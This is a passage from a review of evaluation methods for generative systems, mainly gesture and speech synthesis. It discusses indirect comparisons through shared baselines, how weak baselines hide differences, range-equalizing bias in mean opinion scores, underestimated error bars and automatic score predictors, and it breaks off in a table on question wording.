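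Seven of the 20 systems had reported scores equal to or above those of real speech, which made them look equally good. In the common test, which used 200 raters, the same seven averaged between 2.05 and 3.41 out of 5 for naturalness, while real speech averaged 3.70. The two lowest scores belong to a third-party copy of NaturalSpeech 2 and the altered ParlerTTS, and may reflect problems with adapting a competing system. The other five still ranged from 3.01 to 3.41. Public code made this test possible, but until someone ran it, readers could not see these differences in the published ratings.

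For music, Modrzejewski and colleagues concluded that differences in data, scale and evaluation limit what anyone can learn from comparing systems across papers. The *Survey on the Evaluation of Generative Models in Music* (2025) calls the notion of progress "questionable" if results cannot be compared. The causes are not unique to gesture generation, but none of these works counts how many pairs of systems have been compared directly, so it is unclear whether other fields have as few direct comparisons.

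### How many links would be enough

Nagy and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can reasonably expect a paper to test every rival, because some rivals appeared at other conferences, were trained on other data or have no public code. Many comparisons would also matter little. A musician who wants live accompaniment has little use for a ranking that includes generators of finished songs. In 2024, Nagy and colleagues described the ideal as a graph of comparisons with a few well-connected clusters, each covering one part of the problem.

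Within a cluster, the arrangement of the links matters as much as their number. Suppose 26 systems are equally good and researchers connect them with 25 comparisons of 200 votes each. They could do this in two ways:

- In a chain, each system meets only the next one. An indirect comparison between the two ends adds up the errors from all 25 steps, and the 95% interval for the win rate runs from 20% to 80%.
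- In a star, one system serves as the baseline in every study. Any two of the others are then only two steps apart, and the interval runs from 40% to 60%.

A direct comparison with 200 votes would give a range of 43% to 57%. The star, in which every other system is compared with one shared system, comes close to that for every pair with only 25 of the 325 possible comparisons, six more than the field already has.

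A star design, which compares every other system only with one central system, depends on every group using the same copy of that system. It also has no closed loops in which to check the indirect results. If each group instead tested its new system against two earlier ones, 26 systems would need 49 comparisons, or 15% of the possible pairs. The graph would then contain loops, but some routes between systems would be longer.

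Organizers who already have all the outputs can use the votes so far to choose which pairs to test next. Violeta, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *An Extensive Analysis of the Singing Voice Conversion Challenge 2025 Evaluation Results*, used an algorithm that does this for systems that change the voice or style of a recorded singer. In a trial on the results of the 2023 challenge, it reduced the number of pairs from 351 to 83 without making the ranking less accurate. Such reductions depend on the systems having a consistent order, so circular preferences would cause trouble here too.

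A common baseline is more practical for separate papers, and gesture researchers have already moved some way toward one without planning to. In the 2025 survey, 10 of the 19 direct comparisons were against baselines released with a dataset. These baselines are convenient because they already run on the data, but they are also weak, and a system that nearly every other system beats easily is a poor choice for a common baseline.

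## How weak and outdated baselines hide differences

When two studies each compare a new system with the same baseline, their results help rank the two systems only if raters sometimes prefer the baseline. If the baseline nearly always loses, the results show that both systems are better than a poor one but give very little evidence about which of the two is better.

### Two easy wins

Suppose system A beats an old baseline in 97 of 100 votes, and in a separate study system B beats the same baseline in 98 of 100. The indirect comparison works as before, by subtracting the log-odds and adding the variances:

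A over the baseline: ln(97/3) = 3.476, with variance 1/97 + 1/3 = 0.344

B over the baseline: ln(98/2) = 3.892, with variance 1/98 + 1/2 = 0.510

B over A: 3.892 − 3.476 = 0.416, with variance 0.854

B beats A in an estimated 60% of votes, but the 95% interval runs from 20% to 90%, so B could be far better or far worse than A.

Almost all of the variance comes from the terms 1/3 and 1/2, so the comparison rests on the five votes that the baseline won. The other 195 votes hardly matter. If B had lost one more vote, the estimate would have been a tie, and if it had lost one fewer, B would have been ahead with 75%. (With so few losses the usual approximation is itself rough, but a better formula could not add the missing information.)

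Careless raters could also account for the whole difference. If both systems won every careful vote, but 6% of the votes in A's study and 4% in B's were random clicks, the expected win rates would be 97% and 98%.

Now suppose the baseline is about as good as the two systems. A wins 45 of 100 votes against it and B wins 55.

| Baseline | A's wins | B's wins | B over A | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
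| Old and weak | 97 of 100 | 98 of 100 | 60% | 20% to 90% |
| Close in quality | 45 of 100 | 55 of 100 | 60% | 46% to 72% |

The estimate is the same, but the interval is at most half as wide. Neither pair of studies shows that B is ahead at the usual 5% level. At these percentages, showing that would take about 390 votes in total with the close baseline and about 3,800 with the weak one. A direct comparison would need only about 100.

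Precision falls gradually as the vote becomes more lopsided. If a system wins a share p of n votes, the variance of its log-odds is about 1/(n × p × (1 − p)), which is smallest at p = 50%. The table shows how many votes give the same precision as 100 votes in an even contest.

| Win rate over the baseline | Votes needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100 |
| 70% | 119 |
| 80% | 156 |
| 90% | 278 |
| 95% | 526 |
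| 98% | 1,276 |

A baseline that loses 70% or even 80% of the time is therefore still useful. The trouble starts at around 90%.

### Old baselines in gesture generation

In a 2024 count, Nagy and colleagues found 55 pairs of gesture systems linked only by a shared baseline. For 36 of these pairs, the newest shared baseline dated from 2021 or earlier, which Nagy and colleagues considered probably too weak to separate two leading systems. Another 20 pairs shared a baseline from 2022 or later (the published figures add up to 56, not 55).

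The ten direct comparisons against dataset baselines in the 2025 survey have a similar problem, because Nagy and colleagues call both baselines weak. These are TalkSHOW, released with the SHOW dataset, and EMAGE, released with BEAT2. Excluding these ten leaves direct comparisons between possible contenders for only nine of the 325 possible pairs of systems.

Neither count measures how weak the baselines are, and their age is only a rough guide. In the study by Milkin and colleagues, for example, raters generally put EMAGE ahead of the newer GestureLSM. *Towards Unified Co-Speech Gesture Generation via Hierarchical Implicit Periodicity Learning* (2025) tested a new system against four others, including CaMN, which was released with the BEAT dataset in 2022, and a system by Habibie and colleagues. Thirteen volunteers each watched 20 pairs of clips and preferred the new system to each of these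 two in just over 70% of cases. If the four opponents appeared equally often, each comparison received about 65 votes, and the 95% interval around 70% runs from 58% to 80%. The interval is wide because of the small number of votes rather than the weakness of the baselines.

The volunteers commented that the two older systems' movements were simple and stiff, with the body upright and still. Any newer system that moves more freely is likely to beat them for that reason. Two newer systems could therefore have the same win rate over CaMN even if one follows the speech much better, because many raters will have chosen a winner based on stiffness before considering the speech. More votes would not help, since a single strength score per system does not record why raters preferred it.

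CaMN nevertheless remains popular. It was the most common baseline in the studies with raters that Nagy and colleagues examined in 2024. *SemGes* (Liu, Ghaleb and colleagues, 2025) still described it as the current benchmark model for BEAT and showed raters only two older systems, CaMN and one other.

### The same name on a different system

Researchers can also change a baseline without changing its name, by retraining it on other data, reimplementing it from its description or running it with other settings.

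DiffSHEG, a gesture system from 2024, shows how hard it is to detect a weak baseline. Its developers described its motion as smooth and reported jitter (small, rapid, unnatural body movements) in four of their baselines. A year later, Liu and colleagues listed DiffSHEG among the baselines that jittered, and the 13 volunteers in the 2025 study with CaMN also noticed jitter in it. *SIGGesture* (2024) likewise reports jitter in its baselines.

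The later groups' versions of DiffSHEG may have been worse than the original. Or DiffSHEG may always have jittered a little, and its developers may have judged it more leniently than later researchers, who had their own systems to promote. Readers would need the clips from all the studies to tell which explanation is right.

Retrained baselines are likely to be worse than the originals because developers tune these systems by eye and rarely record how. Researchers who retrain several baselines have to repeat the tuning for each one, and they have less reason to spend weeks on a rival's system than on their own.

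Jitter can also affect which systems raters see. Liu and colleagues calculated automatic scores for four baselines but dropped DiffGesture and LivelySpeaker, which jittered most, before the study with raters. This avoided two comparisons they would have won easily. But if the jitter came from the copies and not from the original systems, the study lost two baselines that might have been informative.

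Differences between versions do not always hurt the baseline. *Retrieving Semantics from the Deep* (2024), which introduced RAG-Gesture, gave CaMN and EMAGE, but not RAG-Gesture, a short piece of motion to start from. The paper also mentions retraining systems on BEAT2 "if needed". To use EMAGE as a link to another study, a reader has to check whether that study also supplied a starting motion and used the same training data.

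Researchers can check whether retraining matters. Wang and colleagues did this for two of RoboGesture's baselines, but they used automatic scores, which can miss faults that raters notice. Having the original developers do the retraining is a stronger safeguard, and Nagy and colleagues arranged this for the systems in their 2025 study. They still warned that moving to a new dataset might have made some systems worse.

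### A baseline left at its default setting

Changing a single setting can make a baseline much harder to beat. *Guidance Matters* (2026) demonstrates this for image generation.

Many image generators start from random noise and remove it step by step. At each step the generator predicts the noise twice, once with the user's prompt and once without it. It then exaggerates the difference:

prediction used = prediction without prompt + ω × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt)

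This technique is called classifier-free guidance, and ω is the guidance scale. A higher ω makes the picture follow the prompt more closely, but too high a value produces garish colors and visible errors. Researchers have proposed many refinements, typically reporting that theirs beats ordinary guidance at a standard value of ω.

*Guidance Matters* tested whether these methods do more than raise ω indirectly. It measured how far each method pushes the prediction in the same direction as ordinary guidance, and averaged this over all steps to get an equivalent guidance scale. It then compared each method with ordinary guidance at the standard ω of 5.5, and again at the equivalent scale. The win rates below are averages over five automatic metrics, for 3,200 prompts and the image generator Stable Diffusion XL.

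| Method | Equivalent scale | Win rate over baseline at 5.5 | Win rate over baseline at equivalent scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Sampling | 12.4 | 70% | 62% |
| CFG++ | 9.1 | 61% | 53% |
| SAG | 7.4 | 60% | 53% |
| TDG | 8.3 | 56% | 48% |
| PAG | 6.0 | 53% | 51% |
| SEG | 6.1 | 52% | 49% |
| FreeU | 7.4 | 47% | 42% |
| APG | 13.3 | 41% | 41% |

Only Z-Sampling keeps a clear lead. The researchers invented TDG for the paper and designed it to score well without improving the pictures. It randomly blanks out parts of the prompt to create a weaker version for comparison. TDG looks better than PAG, a serious method, when both are compared against the standard baseline, but its advantage disappears once the baseline's guidance matches TDG's.

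Ordinary guidance scored 55.8% at the standard setting on GenEval, a separate automatic test of whether pictures contain the right objects, colors and positions. Raising ω to 14.1 increased its score to 59.6%, higher than any of the eight methods.

No people rated these images. Most of the metrics give higher scores to strong guidance even when it spoils the picture, so a higher score for the baseline does not mean that people would prefer its images. But the experiment shows how much a result can depend on one setting of the baseline. Two papers could both report a win over "classifier-free guidance" after using quite different settings for it. The last column cannot be used to rank the eight methods, because each was compared with a baseline that had a different ω. It only shows whether a method adds anything that a user could not get by turning up the guidance.

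### When gains did not add up: document search, 1998–2008

The best-known warning about weak baselines comes from past research on search engines. Researchers in this field test systems on fixed collections of documents and queries, for which people have already marked the relevant documents. They often score systems by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the results.

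Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues, in *Relative Significance is Insufficient*, tabulated the results of 108 papers from 1998 to 2008. Many reported significant improvements over their baselines. Yet on the main search tasks, scores were no higher overall in 2008 than in 1998, and many new results were below the median of systems from a decade earlier. Scores did improve steadily on one specialized task, finding the key pages on a topic.

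Each paper's result depended more on how good its baseline was than on when the paper was published. If one group raises a score from 0.20 to 0.22 and the next group also goes from 0.20 to 0.22, both can report a 10% gain, even though the second hasn't improved on the first. The second group's change might also not help a better system, because it may fix a fault that the better system doesn't have.

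Terrier, a search system freely available since 2005, was a much better baseline. It scored 0.248 on one of the standard collections, and only four results published after its release beat that score.

Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues (2009), in *Improvements that don't add up*, argued that the lack of progress went unnoticed because researchers reported only results from their own experiments. According to Lin (2018), researchers in the field were still comparing their systems with hand-picked baselines almost ten years later.

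Armstrong and colleagues could discover the problem because they could compare scores on the same collection across papers. Studies with human raters have no such common scale. If gesture systems had stopped improving years ago, each new one could still beat CaMN in its own study, and nobody could tell from the published numbers that progress had stopped.

### What an old baseline is good for

Terrier is also a reason to keep old baselines. Because it stayed the same, researchers could compare it with results from several years. A gesture baseline could serve the same purpose if every group showed raters the same clips from it.

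An old baseline can also show that a new method works at all, for example when a gesture system built on a new principle beats a stiff but decent older system. If a method modifies an existing system, that system is the natural baseline, however old it is. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) makes the same exception, provided that nobody uses the results to rank other pairs of systems.

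Researchers can link studies over time without comparing every new system to the oldest one. Suppose a new system would beat an old baseline 97% of the time, and a third system lies halfway between them, beating the baseline 85% of the time and losing to the new system 85% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 50 votes on each of these two comparisons measure the gap between the new system and the baseline slightly more precisely than 100 votes comparing them directly. They also provide a comparison with a system of intermediate quality, which is more useful for judging the next new system.

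### What makes a baseline informative

Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested how the choice of baseline affects a ranking of language models. They had AI judges compare the answers of every pair of 22 models on 750 prompts. Then they treated each model in turn as the only baseline, ranked the models using only the comparisons against it, and checked the result against the full ranking.

Models of middling quality made the best baselines, and the strongest and weakest models made the worst. With one of the judges, the best baseline ordered about 98% of pairs the same way as the full ranking, compared with about 91% for the worst, OpenAI's o3. Agreement with the human ranking from Chatbot Arena was 79% for the best baseline and 66% for o3, which was again the worst.

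The reason is the same as in the example with 97 and 98 votes. o3 was the strongest of the 22 models and beat all the others on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts could not show which of the others was better. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative for two models if their results against the baseline differ. On average, 45% of prompts were informative with o3 as the baseline, compared with 61% with the smaller o3 Mini. They estimate that a study would need 1,372 prompts with o3, or 1,012 with o3 Mini, to detect that one model is better than another on 55% of the informative prompts. The test has only 750.

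The judges were AI models, and the 22 language models may have been closer in quality than gesture systems several years apart. But the statistical argument does not depend on who votes. It also applies to recorded human output, which many studies include. A recording never needs retraining, and every group can use the same file, but it is a poor basis for comparing systems indirectly if it beats all of them nearly every time.

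Researchers usually cannot know in advance which baseline will be close to their system in quality, but they can find out with a small trial. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that 10 prompts and three or more models were enough to predict fairly well which baselines would be informative, and to identify the worst ones. They recommend publishing the share of informative comparisons alongside the results. They also note that researchers have to replace a baseline with a stronger one as systems improve, which conflicts with keeping it fixed for comparisons over time. Including one fixed baseline and one recent one would serve both purposes.

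A baseline close in quality to the systems being tested is of little use if studies use different copies of it. Researchers should therefore reuse the original developers' clips where they can, and publish the version, training data and settings behind any new ones.

Sometimes an outside baseline is unnecessary. Testing MIBURI, DuoGesture and RoboGesture each against the baseline EMAGE would take three sets of votes, and so would comparing the three directly with one another.

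## Why average scores from separate studies do not line up

Readers can compare mean opinion scores from two papers only if a 4 means the same thing to the raters in both studies. Experiments with synthetic speech show that its meaning often differs between studies.

One cause is range-equalizing bias, raters' tendency to use the whole scale however good or bad the stimuli are. A listener who hears a crackling, robotic voice among several good ones will probably give it a 1 and give the others 4s and 5s. Without that voice, the same listener may give low scores for flaws that would have seemed minor beside it.

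### Testing ever smaller top groups

The best measurements of this effect build on a large listening test reported in Cooper and Yamagishi (2021), *How do Voices from Past Speech Synthesis Challenges Compare Today?* In that test, 304 listeners each rated one clip from each of 187 systems on a five-point scale. Most of the clips came from speech synthesis competitions held between 2008 and 2020, and some of the "systems" were recordings of real people.

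Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, tested the better systems again without the weaker ones. They sorted the 187 systems by their first scores, kept the top half, and kept halving until 11 systems remained. Each of the four groups had its own listeners, 200 in all, who heard only clips from that group.

| Systems in the test | Ratings per system | Largest drop from first score | Significant pairs among the top 11 | Rank correlation with first test, top 11 |
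|---|---|---|---|---|
| 187 (first test) | 304 | – | 2 | – |
| 93 | 128 | 1.05 | 11 | 0.83 |
| 46 | 256 | 1.11 | 17 | 0.68 |
| 23 | 384 | 0.89 | 25 | 0.63 |
| 11 | 384 | 1.28 | 25 | 0.31 |

The largest drop was 1.28 points, for a 2011 competition entry that came last among the final 11 systems. No listener gave a 1 to any clip from these 11 systems in the first test, but many did in the last. Scores near the top barely changed, and the largest rise in any of the tests was 0.15, for recordings of a professional audiobook reader. Listeners in the last test still chose high ratings more often than low ones, even though they had not heard the poor systems, so they had only partly adjusted their use of the scale to the systems they heard.

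Part of the drop may come from a change in listeners, because the first test used Japanese listeners and the later ones used native English speakers. One system had already lost more than a point in the test with 93 systems, and the largest drops did not grow steadily as the groups shrank. Comparing the last two tests avoids this problem, since both used native English speakers. The 2011 entry was 0.89 points below its first score among 23 systems and 1.28 below among 11, so it lost another 0.39 when the 12 systems with lower first scores were removed. Some of that could be chance, because only 24 people took the last test.

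The 11 systems form 55 pairs. The first test found a significant difference in 2 of them and the last test in 25. More ratings cannot fully explain the increase, since the test with 46 systems found 17 such pairs with fewer ratings per system than the first test. When a test covers a wide range of quality, listeners need most of the scale to separate bad voices from good ones, which leaves little room for differences among the best. The Bonferroni correction Cooper and Yamagishi used may also have contributed, because it requires stronger evidence for each pair when there are more pairs to test. The 187 systems in the first test form 17,391 pairs. If they set the threshold for the whole test each time, a difference needed much stronger evidence to count as significant in the first test than in the last.

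The rank correlation of 0.31 is low, since 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. However, both pairs of systems that differed significantly in the first test kept their order and still differed significantly. The only systems that swapped places were those the first test had not separated. The first test had therefore not reliably ordered the top 11, even though their 11 different averages looked like a ranking.

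### The falling score of Tacotron 2

Cooper and Yamagishi end their 2023 paper with the case of Tacotron 2, a text-to-speech system from Google. Shen, Pang and colleagues (2017), in *Natural TTS Synthesis by Conditioning WaveNet on Mel Spectrogram Predictions*, introduced it with a score close to that of real speech. Two later papers included it as a baseline, *ESPnet-TTS* (2019), which presents an open speech toolkit, and *StyleTTS* (2022), which presents a newer system. (The first two appeared at conferences in 2018 and 2020.)

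| Paper | Tacotron 2 | Real speech | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | 4.53 | 4.58 | 0.05 |
| *ESPnet-TTS* | 4.20 | 4.46 | 0.26 |
| *StyleTTS* | 3.01 | 4.32 | 1.31 |

Cooper and Yamagishi suggest range-equalizing bias as a possible cause of this pattern. As other systems improve, Tacotron 2 would move toward the bottom of each study's range and listeners would give it lower scores, while real speech would stay near the top. Cooper and Yamagishi warn that comparing the three scores is not valid, because the studies differed in their listeners, sentences, training data, settings, rating-scale steps and vocoders (the components that turn a system's predicted sound features into audio).

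Tacotron 2's scores vary with the test sentences and the version of the system. In Shen and colleagues' tests, it scored 4.53 on sentences like those in its training data, 4.35 on another set of 100 sentences and 4.15 on news headlines. *ESPnet-TTS* compared four versions in one listening test, two from its own toolkit and two from other groups, and their scores ranged from 3.91 to 4.21.

*A Linguistically Motivated Analysis of Intonational Phrasing in Text-to-Speech Systems* (2025) lists another score for Tacotron 2, 3.52, with a warning that such scores are only approximate. According to the paper, Tacotron 2 does much worse on LJSpeech, a public set of recordings of one speaker, than it did in the original Tacotron 2 paper. But the version that scored 4.20 was also trained on LJSpeech. Tacotron 2 has at least four published scores, and no formula converts one into another.

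### Old systems beside modern ones

Le Maguer, King and Harte (2022) ran a more controlled comparison in *Back to the Future*. They took the best entry for each older technique from the 2013 Blizzard Challenge, an annual competition for speech systems, and had listeners rate these entries alongside four modern systems. The old systems scored a full point lower than they had in 2013.

According to Cooper and Yamagishi, the three old systems kept their order, but the difference between two of them was no longer significant. Adding strong systems pushed the old systems' scores closer together, whereas removing weak systems from the shrinking groups had spread the remaining scores out.

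Nine years had passed, so listeners might also have grown used to better voices. Le Maguer, King and Harte followed up in 2024 with four experiments that repeated and extended the 2013 challenge. *Innovative Research Sheds Light on Limitations of Popular Evaluation Metric*, from their research center, ADAPT, reports that scores were affected by both weaker and stronger systems in the test. The three researchers recommend MUSHRA's side-by-side ratings until there is a better method.

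### What moves and what survives

These experiments indicate that a system's absolute score can move by a point or more when it is rated alongside different systems. A clear order within one test tends to hold when the other systems change, but the evidence for this is limited to two significant pairs from the first test of the top 11 and three systems from 2013. Small differences within a test do not reliably hold.

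It might seem that readers could fix the problem by looking at each system's lead over a shared baseline instead of its raw score. Stretching the scale changes the leads as well. Suppose systems A and B are equally good and two groups test them in separate studies. Both studies include the baseline X and real speech, but A's study also includes a very poor old system. Let q be the score that raters would give a system if its company had no influence, and suppose raters go halfway toward using the full scale:

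score = ½ × q + ½ × [1 + 4 × (q − worst) / (best − worst)]

Here "worst" and "best" are the lowest and highest q in the study.

| | q | Score in A's study | Score in B's study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 1.5 | 1.25 | – |
| Baseline X | 3.5 | 3.58 | 2.25 |
| New system (A or B) | 4.0 | 4.17 | 3.50 |
| Real speech | 4.5 | 4.75 | 4.75 |

A's raw score is 0.67 points higher than B's, but B's lead over X is 0.67 points larger than A's (1.25 against 0.58). Both comparisons are wrong, although the order within each study is correct. The formula is a simplification, but the size of the effect is realistic. X scores 1.33 points lower in B's study than in A's, which is close to the largest drop Cooper and Yamagishi measured.

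As with mismatched copies of a baseline, adding raters would not correct the error.

### Repeating the same test

Average scores change little when a test is repeated under the same conditions. Camp, Kenter and colleagues (2023), in *MOS vs. AB*, repeated 113 listening tests, most of them MOS tests, from a collection Google had built over a year. They used the same questions, rating scales and clips, with about 1,000 clips per test and one rating per clip. On average, a system's MOS differed by 0.07 points between the two runs, with no general shift up or down. Each MOS test contained clips from only one system, so clips from other systems could not affect its score.

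Camp and colleagues mainly wanted to know which kind of test is better for comparing two systems. They chose 40 cases in which Google had run both an A/B test of the two systems and a separate MOS test of each. In the A/B tests, listeners heard two clips and said which was better and by how much, on a scale from −3 to 3. To avoid favoring either method, they drew equally from cases where both methods had found a significant difference, where only one had, and where neither had.

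The A/B results from the first run had a correlation of 0.975 with those from the second. For the difference between two separate MOS tests, the correlation was only 0.835. The rank correlation was also higher for the A/B results, at 0.81 against 0.60, but the confidence intervals for these two values overlap.

Separate MOS tests did much better when the systems were further apart in quality. When Camp and colleagues paired each system with another chosen at random, the correlation for the difference between MOS tests rose to 0.945. But researchers seldom need a listening test to tell a very good system from a very bad one, and the pairs that Google's teams had chosen to compare were mostly close in quality.

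The conditions for comparing separate scores were also unusually good, because a single company ran all the tests and both systems in a pair spoke the same sentences. Two papers from different research groups usually have much less in common.

### Why the error bars are too small

Papers often print a 95% interval next to each MOS, and readers may take two intervals that don't overlap as proof of a difference. The usual calculation starts from the standard error, the standard deviation of the ratings divided by the square root of their number, and assumes that the ratings are independent of each other.

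Camp and colleagues used repeated tests to check whether the usual standard errors account for the differences between runs. If a test has standard error σ, two runs should differ by 2σ/√π on average, or about 1.13σ. For MOS tests, the usual standard errors predicted an average difference of 0.024 points, but the actual average was 0.068, or 2.83 times as large. For A/B tests, the actual difference was 1.67 times the predicted one.

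The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of ratings, so a factor of 2.83 means that 1,000 ratings gave the researchers only as much information as 125 independent ones would have. If the paper's 95% interval were calculated with a standard error too small by that factor, it would contain the true score about 51% of the time, or about 76% with the A/B factor.

The main reason is that one person's ratings are related. A strict listener who rates 20 clips gives 20 low scores, and the usual formula treats these as 20 separate pieces of evidence that the system is poor. If each listener gives m ratings, and any two ratings by the same listener have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average grows by a factor of

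1 + (m − 1) × ρ

If each listener gives 20 ratings and ratings from the same listener have a correlation of 0.37, the variance of the average score is about 8 times what it would be if all the ratings were independent. A standard error calculated as if they were independent is then too small by a factor of 2.83.

Researchers can correct for this without knowing ρ by resampling the listeners. The standard form of resampling, bootstrapping, treats the collected ratings as a stand-in for all possible ratings. For a study with 1,000 ratings, a program draws 1,000 of them at random, allowing repeats, and averages them. It does this thousands of times, and the standard deviation of the averages is the estimated standard error. This version still treats the ratings as independent, because it draws them one at a time.

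To resample by listener, the program draws listeners one at a time and includes all of each listener's ratings, until the sample has the original number of ratings. Some samples will contain the strict listener twice and others not at all, so the averages vary more. For MOS tests, this method predicted a difference of 0.069 between runs, and the observed difference was 0.068. For A/B tests, it predicted 0.045, and the observed difference was 0.050.

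Camp and colleagues also checked that drawing ratings in large blocks does not by itself inflate the standard errors. When they shuffled the ratings among made-up listeners with the same numbers of ratings as the real ones, the standard errors fell back to about their usual values, which are too small.

This problem affects A/B tests less, probably because a strict listener is strict about both clips, so most of the strictness cancels out. The difference between runs was also significantly related to the number of listeners in MOS tests, but not in A/B tests. A group that can recruit only a few listeners therefore has another reason to choose a direct comparison.

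Shen and colleagues reported a score of 4.53 ± 0.07 for Tacotron 2. If the correction factor of 2.83 applied there too, the interval would be about ±0.19, which is as large as Tacotron 2's lead over the strongest older system in the paper. Their tests collected at least eight ratings per clip instead of one, so the right factor may differ. Even a correct interval covers only a repeat of the same test, not a test with different sentences or rival systems.

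### Anchors

If raters stretched the scale as regularly as in the example with A, B and X, two shared reference points, X and real speech, would be enough to correct for it. A and B each score exactly halfway between the two in their own study, so a reader could tell that they are equally good. Anchors, like the degraded clip in MUSHRA, rely on this idea.

Cooper and Yamagishi cite a MUSHRA experiment in which researchers kept the anchors the same and changed the other clips. Scores still depended on whether the test contained more good clips or more bad ones. Anchors fix the ends of the scale, but not how listeners use the range between them.

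*MUSHRA-1S* (2025) tries to remove the influence of other systems. Listeners rate one system at a time, always next to the same reference and anchor. One experiment tested codecs, which are programs that compress speech. The average scores for the reference, the anchor and three codecs were within 1.4 points, on a 100-point scale, of those from an ordinary MUSHRA test.

The two tests gave different results for a fourth codec, Stablecodec. It scored lower than two similar codecs when listeners rated it on its own, but not when they heard the codecs side by side. The researchers collected more responses for the side-by-side test and ran the single-system test again, but the disagreement remained. The new method may be good enough to place a system roughly on a common scale, though the ranking of systems of similar quality can still depend on whether listeners hear them together.

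### Rating old samples again

A more direct solution is to collect clips from many past studies and have the same people rate them all. The 2021 test of 187 systems did this, and the systems within each competition came out in much the same order as before, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.98. But the scores themselves changed, typically by 0.2 to 0.8 points depending on the competition. The original ratings were therefore good evidence of which entries were better in a given year, but poor evidence for comparing entries from different years.

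Clips from different competitions still differ in other ways when they are all rated in one test. Each competition supplied its own training recordings, and Cooper and Yamagishi found that listeners preferred professional speakers to amateurs. The best text-to-speech entry from 2016 scored 3.63, significantly lower than the best entry from 2013, which scored 4.01. Cooper and Yamagishi think the training recordings probably explain this, rather than a decline in the technology. Even real speech from the same speaker scored higher in the 2009 material than in the 2008 material, apparently because the sound quality was better.

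They partly avoided this problem by comparing each system with real speech from the same competition, after adjusting for how each listener used the scale. By that measure, the gap between the best system and real speech shrank over the years, apart from one exceptionally good entry in 2010.

Re-rating is only possible if somebody has kept the clips. It also has to be repeated as new systems appear, because a system released after the test has no score on the common scale. A test that covers a decade of systems hides differences between the best ones, which is why the first test could separate only 2 of the 55 pairs of top systems.

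### Automatic predictors as a common scale

A program that predicts listeners' scores could put old and new systems on one scale without another listening test. Speech researchers train these programs on clips that people have already rated, and now use them widely.

Automatic predictors' scores are only as consistent as the human ratings used to train them. Cooper (2025), in *Progress and Challenges in DNN-based Objective Quality Assessment of Synthesized Speech*, warns that researchers cannot simply pool ratings from separate MOS tests to get more training data, because a 4 does not mean the same thing in every test. Predictors are also less accurate for new kinds of systems and for languages outside their training data. MOSNet, an early predictor, correlated at about 0.9 with human scores for voice-conversion systems from a competition it had trained on. A later version correlated at only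 0.03 with the ratings in the 2021 test.

Newer predictors are much better, but they still struggle to rank systems that are close together. In September 2026, Kusunoki, Ochiai and colleagues tested six of them on speech enhancement, the removal of noise and other distortions from recordings (*How Reliable Are Predicted MOS for Reproducing Human System-Level Preferences*). For every pair of systems, they checked whether the predicted scores gave the same result as human scores, counting a difference of 0.125 points or less as a tie.

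On the larger of two datasets, with 23 systems, the best predictor got about 23% of pairs wrong, even though its rank correlation with the human scores was 0.94. A correlation over 23 systems mostly reflects the many pairs that are far apart, so it can stay high while the predictor misjudges the close ones. On the smaller dataset, with five systems, the best predictor got about a third of pairs wrong.

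Averaging several predictors helped somewhat, but even the best combination was wrong on about 17% of pairs in the larger dataset. The researchers could identify that combination only because they already had the human scores.

On the larger dataset, predictors predicted the wrong winner in at most 7.6% of pairs, while errors involving ties affected between 20.8% and 40.4%. Most were more likely to predict a winner where people had heard no clear difference than to miss a difference that people had heard. They are therefore reasonably safe for finding large gaps but risky as evidence of a new system's narrow lead, which is often what a paper needs to show.

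Additional training on a few hundred rated clips made some predictors far more accurate on the smaller dataset, as long as the clips came from the systems and speakers being compared. One of them, Distill-MOS, then matched human judgments on 98.8% of pairs. When the extra clips came from other systems and speakers, the figure was 44.2%, lower than before the extra training. The best predictor in this harder test, which is the one that applies to newly invented systems, reached about 86%.

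Researchers can also train predictors on preferences. They take two clips that the same listener rated and train the predictor to identify which one scored higher, ignoring the scores' exact values. Cooper reports that this makes predictors less vulnerable to range-equalizing bias and lets researchers combine ratings from different tests.

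## How study design changes scores and rankings

Two studies of the same systems can disagree because researchers also choose what to ask, how raters answer, what raters see or hear, and who the raters are. In *Why We Should Report the Details in Subjective Evaluation of TTS*, Chiang, Huang and Lee (2023) tested this with three well-known text-to-speech systems, Tacotron 2, FastSpeech2 and VITS. They had people rate the same set of 200 clips in twelve separate tests, changing the question or the raters each time. The paper counts at least three different rankings, and ranking by average score alone gives four of the six possible orders.

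### Shifts, stretches and reorderings

Suppose q is the score a system would get under some standard design. A simple way to describe its score under another design is

score = c + k × q + e

where c and k are the same for every system and e differs from system to system.

- **Shift (c).** All scores go up or down by the same amount. The order and the gaps stay the same, and readers can cancel the shift by subtracting the score of a shared baseline.
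- **Stretch (k).** All gaps grow or shrink by the same factor. The order stays the same, but differences become easier or harder to see. Readers need two shared reference points to undo this.
- **Reordering (e).** The design helps some systems more than others. If A is ahead under the standard design, B overtakes it once B's extra gain is larger than k times the original gap.

Shared baselines cannot correct for e, because the baseline's e can't be used to estimate A's or B's. Systems of similar quality are the easiest to reorder, and they are usually the ones readers want to rank.

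### Question wording

Chiang and colleagues used four clips of each of 50 sentences, one from each of three systems and one human recording. Nine people rated every clip, so each average below is based on 450 ratings and has a published 95% interval of about ±0.1. To test the effect of wording, they recruited four groups of nine native English speakers in the United States through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and gave each group different instructions.

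| Instructions | FastSpeech2 | Tacotron 2 | VITS | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate naturalness, one-word labels | 3.11 | 3.16 | 3.40 | 4.28 |
| Rate naturalness, every step described | 3.06 | 3.23 | 3.14 | 3.96 |
| Rate the level of distortion | 3.00 | 3.20 | 3.98 | 4.57 |
| Rate naturalness, with a list of things to consider | 2.96 | 3.10 | 2.95 | 3.89 |

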